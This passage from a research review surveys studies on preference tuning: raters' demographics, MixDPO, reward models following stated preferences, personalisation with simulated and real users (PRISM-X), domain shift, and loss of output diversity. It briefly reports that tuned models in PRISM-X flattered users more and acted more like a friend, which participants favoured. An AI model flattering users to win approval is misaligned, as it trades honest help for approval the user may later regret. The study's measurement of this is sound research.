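When the candidates all express the same values, the judge has to choose arbitrarily, and the model learns nothing about values from the label. Adding more models helped only with traditional and survival values. The varied candidates worked best in 31 of the 32 tested combinations of value, training method and model size. The exception was giving the smaller model ten example answers with survival values in its prompt, without tuning.

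The comparison with PRISM's own responses is not quite fair, because PRISM's models were told to keep to 50 words, which left less room to express any values. The judge also measured only values, not whether the answers were still useful, and a strong shift towards a value can come with worse answers. While training the 70-billion-parameter model towards self-expression, the team had to raise β from 0.05 to 0.2 because the model had started to produce strings of numbers or repeat itself.

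### What Community Alignment adds

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build the Community Alignment dataset. For each opening prompt, annotators chose among three varied responses and one ordinary one, based on their own opinions rather than a set of rules.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
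| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | None | None | 2,582 |

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so when two people rate responses differently, it is hard to tell whether their tastes differ or only their prompts do. Community Alignment has many people judge the same responses to shared prompts, which separates the two explanations. It also has more conversations per person, which makes it easier to learn one individual's taste.

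The tuning tests used PRISM prompts and a judge's labels, so they support the way Community Alignment generates its candidate responses but do not measure how much its human labels improve a model.

### Training on one group's ratings

The most direct way to see whether raters' backgrounds matter is to train separate models on different groups' ratings, as Ali and colleagues did with ratings of responses about gender. Every participant rated responses from the same pool, so differences between groups don't come from differences in topic.

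Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but the detailed results list that figure under sensitivity, a different quality.) These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than scores. In that case, if half of the women rated a response above some level of toxicity, about 45% of the men would.

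People within a group also disagreed a good deal. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group. So a model tuned on one group's ratings still averages over people with quite different views.

The team tuned seven models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference in score |
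|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. In both comparisons of emotional awareness, the model trained on the more generous group's ratings scored lower. This may be because a model learns to write mediocre answers if raters give them high marks.

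The results show that a developer who recruits raters mostly from one group can shift a model's behaviour slightly without intending to. It remains unknown whether conservatives would prefer the model trained on conservatives' ratings, because GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same standard.

The rating scale had an effect of similar size. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with yes-or-no ratings. But the team made the shorter scales by merging the five-point ratings, and dropped the neutral ones from the yes-or-no version. That version may have done worse partly because it had less data, and people might also answer differently if they saw only two options.

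How the team handled disagreement mattered more than either, and the choice of algorithm also had a large effect. When the team trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. When the team trained for low toxicity alone, DPO lowered it by 0.243. The two goals partly conflict, and participants rated about a fifth of the emotionally aware responses as toxic.

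### Letting the strength of preference vary

Instead of training a model for each group, a developer can change the loss so that one model handles mixed preferences better. DPO uses the same β for every pair, which amounts to assuming that all annotators react equally strongly to a given difference in quality. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace this single number with a range of values, and learn the range during training:

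loss = −log( average over β of σ( β × ( L(x, chosen) − L(x, rejected) ) ) )

Suppose MixDPO's β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, averaging DPO's usual 0.1. At the start of training, both methods push the model equally hard. Suppose the model later favours the rejected response strongly, with a log-ratio 50 higher than the chosen one's. DPO gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of 0.7%, for a loss of 5.0. MixDPO gives it 13%, for a loss of 2.0, because the annotator may have had only a weak preference. MixDPO's push to correct the model is about a seventh as strong as DPO's.

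The team hopes that this will stop common but weak preferences from outweighing rare but strong ones. It could also do the reverse, because minority labels are likely to be among those the model gets badly wrong, and MixDPO gives less weight to these pairs. The loss has no information about who the annotator was or how strongly they felt.

Imai and colleagues tested two versions, each with a different bell-like curve for β. They trained on PRISM, on the English part of Community Alignment, and on HH-RLHF as a more uniform control. GPT-4-Turbo compared each tuned model's answers to 425 prompts with those of the same model after SFT only.

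| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

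The log-normal version of MixDPO was never worse than DPO, but its lead was statistically significant only for Pythia on PRISM. The gamma version did best on PRISM, but on HH-RLHF it scored below DPO by 11 points with Pythia and 17 with Llama. In theory, MixDPO should become ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform, but the gamma version did badly on HH-RLHF even though the learned range narrowed fastest there. With Pythia on Community Alignment, every method made the model worse than SFT alone.

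These win rates reflect average quality. For individual groups, the team measured the preference margin, which is how much higher a model's log-probability is for the chosen response than for the rejected one. On PRISM, Pythia's margins were larger with MixDPO than with DPO across age, gender, education and employment. Larger margins don't show that a group is better served, because doubling all of a model's margins wouldn't change which response it ranks higher for anyone. The model also can't distinguish between users, so it can't adapt to them. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers differences in how strongly people prefer something, not in what they prefer.

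### Following a stated preference

Adapting to a user should be easiest when the user says what they want. RLHF can teach a model to do this only if the reward model scores the answer that fits the request higher than the others. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models do this.

Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, in styles that differed in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Another model call then wrote a prompt to suit each response, so the correct answer for one prompt is a wrong answer for the other three. For the task of defining armed robbery, a short, formal response went with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one went with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

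The best reward model picked the right response from a pair 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the choice was among all four responses, the best result was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. Many errors came from small changes in wording. When Zhou and Li phrased the same request in three ways, the most accurate reward model ranked the four responses identically in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model asked to rank them, was about as accurate but gave identical rankings in 16% of cases.

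All the prompts and responses are synthetic. The test also assumes that each prompt has one right answer, which people might dispute when two styles are close. Still, most reward models learn from data in which one response is better for everybody, and these results suggest that they don't fully learn to change their scoring criteria on request.

### Adapting from a few examples

Most users never describe their taste, so a model has to infer it from a few choices. Researchers usually study this with simulated users, because real users would have to come back to test every new version of a method.

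Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, simulate each user with ten public reward models. A user's score for a response is a weighted average of the ten models' scores, and the weights differ between users to give them different tastes. With the setting used in the experiments, most of the weight usually falls on one reward model. The simulated users judged responses from eight strong models to each prompt. On about half of the prompts, no response was the favourite of a majority. When the team instead used one reward model to simulate people with different backgrounds, a majority shared a favourite on almost 90% of prompts.

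To test adaptation, the team showed Llama-3-8B-Instruct one, three or five of a user's past choices on similar prompts, then asked it to answer a new prompt. It did best when it saw only the responses the user preferred, and adding the rejected ones made the results worse. But even rejected responses falsely labelled as preferred worked better than no examples. All eight models that supplied the responses were stronger than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it could improve by copying their writing, whatever the user's taste. Part of the gain therefore comes from better average quality rather than adaptation to the user.

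A new user may have no relevant history. In a second experiment, the team searched a database of 10,000 simulated users for those with similar tastes and used three of their choices on related prompts. This worked slightly better than using the new user's own choices on unrelated prompts.

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) uses personas that look more like real people. The team created 1,586 of them from US census records and added personality traits, values and habits. GPT-4 first answered a question from PRISM without knowing anything about the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona's values. The team counted the rewritten answer as the preferred one. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. High agreement was to be expected, because GPT-4 had written both answers.

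To check the simulation, 80 people imitated 20 of the personas, four people to each. Their agreement with GPT-4 was high, mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa. But because the participants were role-playing too, the result shows only that people and GPT-4 have similar ideas about what a certain kind of person would like, and those ideas may be stereotypes.

### A test with the original raters

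*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a much stronger test. It brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had each person talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released, and another was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third was also trained on that person's own ratings, and the fourth was a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt.

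The personalised model places ten learned tokens, which are strings of numbers and not words, in front of each user's prompt. Its loss combines two versions of the DPO loss:

loss = α × ( DPO loss with the user's own tokens ) + ( 1 − α ) × ( DPO loss with general tokens )

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the model learns about individuals and how much about people in general. Each user's tokens are a mixture of components shared by all users, so the model can learn something about a person from only a few ratings.

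| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating out of 100, compared with the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on all ratings and the person's own | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on all ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| As released | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from pooled ratings, and learning about the individual added only 1.5 points. Pooling contradictory tastes did not leave everyone worse off, though Kirk and colleagues had expected that it might. They suggest that the pooled model may already adapt a little, because people with different tastes ask about different things. The average could also hide larger benefits for people with unusual tastes.

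The experiment doesn't show that the variety of raters caused the improvement. Showing this would require another model, tuned on the same number of ratings from a narrow group and tested on the same people.

Length also explains part of the result. The two tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the released model and 262 for the one with a description in its prompt. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a response by 57%. After the team adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a clear lead over the released one, while the pooled model's lead shrank much more. Personal ratings may therefore account for more of the real improvement than they appear to in the raw scores. The tuned models also flattered users more and acted more like a friend. Participants favoured both behaviours, though neither is obviously good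 for them in the long run.

Describing the person in the prompt worked badly, particularly when the description gave only facts such as age, gender and employment. Those versions were rated 52 on average, compared with 59 when the prompt also summarised the person's stated preferences and past choices, which was about the same as the released model. The team cautions that larger models with better prompts would probably make better use of this information.

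Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, much as in PERSONA. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones, but they were far less accurate for individuals. Even after reading a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations, its accuracy fell to 32%. People weren't perfectly consistent either, but their rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

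The order of the models strongly affected the simulated users' rankings. In their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last model best in 7%, while real participants slightly preferred the last position. Simulated users also resembled one another much more than real participants did. They tended to discuss remote work and universal basic income, and only real participants brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, or Israel and Palestine. A test with simulated users can therefore miss the subjects on which people are most likely to want different answers.

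## Performance on tasks outside the preference data

Developers can't collect preferences for every task users will bring, so a tuned model has to apply what it learned on some tasks to others. Researchers call the kind of task in the training data the source domain and the new kind the target domain. The generalisation gap is the win rate on the source domain minus the win rate on the target domain.

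Tuning can also make a model's answers more alike, which a win rate doesn't measure. A model that writes the same good story every time may win every comparison but be little use to someone who wants ten different ideas.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested both properties in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. (This is a different Kirk from the one who led the PRISM studies.) They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 example summaries for SFT and 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model, then tested it on news articles. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with human-written ones.

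RLHF summarized both Reddit posts and news better than SFT, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model did better than either method. But performance dropped by about the same amount for all three from Reddit to news. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit pairs to 71.6% on news pairs, even though annotators agree less about news. The drop for best-of-16 therefore came mainly from the SFT model that wrote the summaries.

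RLHF had a clearer advantage when the team tested models trained to follow instructions. On AlpacaEval, a fairly easy change of prompts, RLHF and SFT lost similar amounts of performance. On requests with several steps that build on each other, RLHF lost much less than SFT. The team suggests that RLHF's advantage grows as new tasks become less like the training data.

A small human check raises doubts about the news result. On 25 articles, GPT-4 chose the RLHF model's summary over the human-written one 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. Human judges chose each model's summary 30% of the time. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but part of RLHF's lead on news may come from GPT-4 judging summaries differently from people.

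### Six methods and four set-ups

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more methods. Besides SFT, DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO, they tested ORPO, which adds a term to the SFT loss that makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. They trained each model in four set-ups:

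- **Source only:** SFT and preference tuning both use Reddit data.
- **Mixed SFT:** SFT uses Reddit and news data, and preference tuning uses Reddit data.
- **Target SFT:** SFT uses news data, and preference tuning uses Reddit data.
- **Machine-made labels:** both stages use news data. Llama-3.3-70B writes three summaries of each article, and the team labels each of them as better than the human-written summary.

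GPT-5-nano then compared the tuned models' summaries with human-written ones. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 45.0% on Reddit and 16.0% on news:

| Method | Reddit, source only | News, source only | News, mixed SFT | News, target SFT | News, machine-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 59.6% | 36.1% | 57.3% | 54.9% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 78.5% |
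| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 55.4% | 56.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 57.0% | 57.1% | 82.4% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 58.1% | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 60.7% | 63.1% | 80.2% |

When trained only on Reddit data, DPO did best on Reddit but scored 47 points lower on news, while GRPO scored only 4 points lower. (The 32-point gap for DPO in the paper's text comes from a run without SFT.) PPO scored 15 points higher on news than on Reddit. Rafailov and colleagues had found the opposite order on news, with DPO ahead of PPO, so neither result supports a general rule.

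A small gap can also be misleading. PPO's gap is negative partly because tuning on Reddit preferences lowered the model's Reddit win rate from 59.6% to 44.3%. Source-only DPO gave the other model, OLMo-3-7B, a gap of just one point, but it hardly changed the win rates, which went from 41.8% to 41.1% on Reddit and from 39.1% to 40.1% on news. After mixed SFT, DPO widened OLMo's gap to 21 points but left it far better at both tasks, with win rates of 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news.

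Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the way a developer adapts a model matters more than the tuning method. For Llama, this holds mainly because of the machine-made labels, which raise the average news win rate of the five preference-tuning methods from 49% to 77%. Mixed and target SFT raise it to about 60%. That gain of about 11 points is smaller than the 24-point gap between the best and worst methods with Reddit data only. The choice of method matters less after SFT on news.

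Training order also made a surprisingly large difference. Llama's news win rate was 56.4% after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2% after SFT on Reddit and then news. The team suggests that training on news last damaged the summarising skills learned from Reddit. That doesn't explain why SFT on news alone reached 54.9%.

### What the machine-made labels teach

The machine-made labels closely match the final test. They rank Llama-3.3-70B's summaries above human-written ones, and the test checks whether GPT-5-nano prefers the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones. When the team checked 200 of the training pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred Llama's news summary 96.5% of the time.

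SFT on the machine's summaries reached 83.4%, and no preference-tuning method did better. So the gain apparently came from imitating the larger model rather than from the comparisons. This fits the evidence from Pan and colleagues that DPO's performance depends mostly on the chosen response.

The gain also does not seem to depend much on learning about news. After SFT on machine-written news summaries, Llama won 95.7% of comparisons on Reddit posts, compared with 59.6% after SFT on Reddit summaries. The judge evidently preferred the larger model's writing style in both domains.

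A second experiment used questions to engineers on Reddit as the source domain and questions to cooks as the target domain. The gaps were small for every method, at most about 8 points in either direction for Llama. Readers in both places may value clear, direct answers equally, whereas news summaries have their own conventions.

The judge may also have missed a real difference. When a user asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the answer from a model tuned on engineers' answers covered fat, smoke and fire risk. Answers from models trained on cooking data focused more on stock, gravy and flavour. The judge often rated both kinds of answer as helpful. Volunteers agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other, but they did not need to know anything about either subject to take part.

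### Measuring how varied the outputs are

Karouzos and colleagues took their measures of output diversity from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues. Both teams sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared the responses in three ways.

Syntactic diversity is the number of different word sequences, one to five tokens long, divided by the number expected in a text of that length. Without this correction, long responses would look repetitive because common words recur. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings, so a score of 0 means all the embeddings are the same.

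The measure of logical diversity uses a model to classify whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. In the 2026 scores, a value above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. A higher score isn't always better, because two summaries of one article shouldn't contradict each other.

These scores can describe several responses to one prompt or one response to each of many prompts. A model may give the same answer each time it sees a prompt but answer different prompts differently, or it may write about every subject in the same style.

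In the 2023 experiment, RLHF greatly reduced syntactic and semantic diversity among summaries of the same post. The reduction across different posts was much smaller. Logical diversity hardly changed. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, but its summaries varied across posts about as much as those from SFT, or more, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss. A stronger drift penalty lowered both quality and diversity, although it should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point.

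The team found no meaningful differences in diversity for instruction following. It suspects the measures work poorly on long answers, so the evidence on diversity comes almost entirely from summaries.

### Are better scores bought with narrower outputs?

The semantic diversity scores for Llama-3.1-8B on news show that the choice of data can matter more than whether a model has had preference tuning:

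| Method | Source only | Mixed SFT | Target SFT | Machine-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

With Reddit data only, every preference-tuning method reduced diversity, which supports the 2023 finding, but none did after target SFT. The lowest diversity scores came from machine-made labels, where SFT had reduced diversity to 0.07 before any preference tuning. At that score, 16 summaries of the same article have an average similarity of 0.93.

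The summaries also became alike across subjects. A DPO model trained on machine-made labels used the same outline for articles about food trends, Greek islands and football rules: the article discusses something, the author argues or advises something, and the article also recommends something. The team attributes this to the smaller model copying the larger model's predictable style.

High scores often go with narrow outputs here, but not always. With machine-made labels, GRPO won 80.2% of news comparisons with a diversity of 0.25, while SFT won 83.4% with a diversity of 0.07. GRPO was thus more than three times as diverse, with a win rate about 3 points lower. GRPO started from that same SFT model, so reinforcement learning restored some of the variety. With Reddit data only, GRPO beat DPO on both news performance and diversity.

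Karouzos and colleagues argue that exploration in reinforcement learning preserves variety. That may be right for GRPO, but PPO had the lowest diversity of all the methods trained only on Reddit data. The transfer results also differ from those of 2023, when SFT and RLHF had similar gaps on news. In the 2026 results, the gap with Llama-3.1-8B was 24 points for SFT and 4 for GRPO.

Losing some of this variety may do no harm, because bad summaries can go wrong in many ways. The Reddit-only SFT model had the most varied news summaries but won only 36.1% of comparisons.

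### The same training stages with different data

A follow-up study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), examined two versions of the open model Olmo 3. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two larger models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT model and was trained on about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources.

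The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the original model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | After SFT | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed little diversity from Think partly because little remained. But the loss was also proportionally smaller, at about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity compared with more than a third of Instruct's. The DPO prompts came from the same pool, but the preference pairs and the starting models differed, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It does show that the share of diversity DPO removes can vary.

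Reinforcement learning applied directly to the original model preserved 93% of its diversity, but the resulting model's stories were no better than the original's. Think and Instruct, by contrast, won more than 97% of comparisons against the original. Think's largest losses of diversity included a 78% drop on prompts from PRISM, where different users are especially likely to want different answers.

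The team also measured diversity among correct responses only, to separate useful variety from mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in diversity remained when only correct responses were counted. On the coding test MBPP, 38% remained, so most of the loss there came from having fewer wrong answers.

### Choosing varied responses on purpose

If the data can narrow a model's outputs, a better choice of preference pairs might widen them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, tested this directly. Their method, DivPO, uses the ordinary DPO loss and changes only which responses make up each pair:

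1. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Responses near the top of the range of scores become candidates for the chosen response, and those near the bottom become candidates for the rejected one.
3. The most unusual top candidate becomes the chosen response, and the most typical bottom candidate becomes the rejected one.

A threshold sets the size of the two groups. If scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and the threshold is 30%, the chosen response must score at least 0.17 and the rejected one at most 0.13. At a threshold of 0%, the method picks the best and worst responses. A response can count as unusual if the model was unlikely to write it, if it contains rare words, or if another language model rates it as unusual.

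The first task was to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The team tuned the model on fresh responses throughout training, then used it to generate 10,000 people. On average, 8.5% of the attributes were distinct after ordinary DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. Quality hardly changed, because one name is as good as another in this task.

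The second task, listing five words for a story with a given title, does have better and worse answers. The team sampled 16 lists, or 80 words, per title. The win rates are against the model before tuning. A response counted as unusual if the model was unlikely to write it.

| Training | Different words out of 80 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.1 | 83.5% |
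| DivPO, 1% threshold | 26.2 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, 10% threshold | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, 20% threshold | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, 30% threshold | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, 50% threshold | 72.1 | 39.7% |

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, DivPO with a 30% threshold increased story diversity by 74.6% but had a win rate 16 points lower than DPO's, although they report that win rates stayed similar. At the 10% threshold the win rates were similar, but diversity was only about 10% higher. Even this gain is uncertain, because a 1% threshold, which should select nearly the same pairs as DPO, produced five fewer different words than DPO, a larger difference than the gain at 10%.

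The quality loss may be overstated, because the reward model used to score the results was also used to select the training pairs. Ordinary DPO always trains on the response with the highest reward score, which gives it an advantage in this test. At any given quality score, DivPO's responses were at least as varied as those from the alternatives, including DPO with other values of β and the original model at other temperatures.

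The effect was smaller when the original model turned the word lists into full stories. Sixteen stories written from DivPO's lists at the 30% threshold contained 814 different words, compared with 708 in sixteen written from DPO's lists. A wider vocabulary doesn't guarantee more varied plots.

The experiment shows that pair selection is one cause of narrow outputs, since the prompts and the loss stayed the same. It is probably not the only cause, because SFT on the highest-scoring lists, which uses no rejected responses, left 22.8 different words, fewer than DPO. The test prompts closely resembled the training prompts, so it is unclear whether the added variety would carry over to other tasks.

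### The number of prompts

None of these studies varies the number of different prompts while keeping the number of labels fixed. DivPO used one prompt for the invented people and 5,000 titles for the stories. In the Olmo 3 comparison, the text sources, task types and starting models all changed. The experiments that varied the balance of prompts and responses within a fixed budget mostly tested models on prompts like those in training, so they don't show how the breadth of prompts affects transfer either.

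The closest test comes from the domain-shift study, in which Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on a tenth of the machine-labelled news data. On news, the win rates of SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO stayed within 1.5 points of their full-dataset values. On Reddit, the unfamiliar domain, SFT fell by 3.0 points and ORPO by 4.5, while DPO and KTO barely changed. Fewer prompts may do more harm on new tasks than on familiar ones, but the evidence is weak because the number of training pairs also fell.

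All of those prompts were also news articles, so adding more of them doesn't add more kinds of task. A better test would compare labels from one task with the same number of labels spread over ten, have the same model write all the responses, and measure performance on an eleventh task.

More prompts alone are unlikely to keep outputs varied. The full set of machine-made labels covered about 287,000 news examples, yet training on it produced some of the least varied outputs in the study, because its responses all had much the same style.
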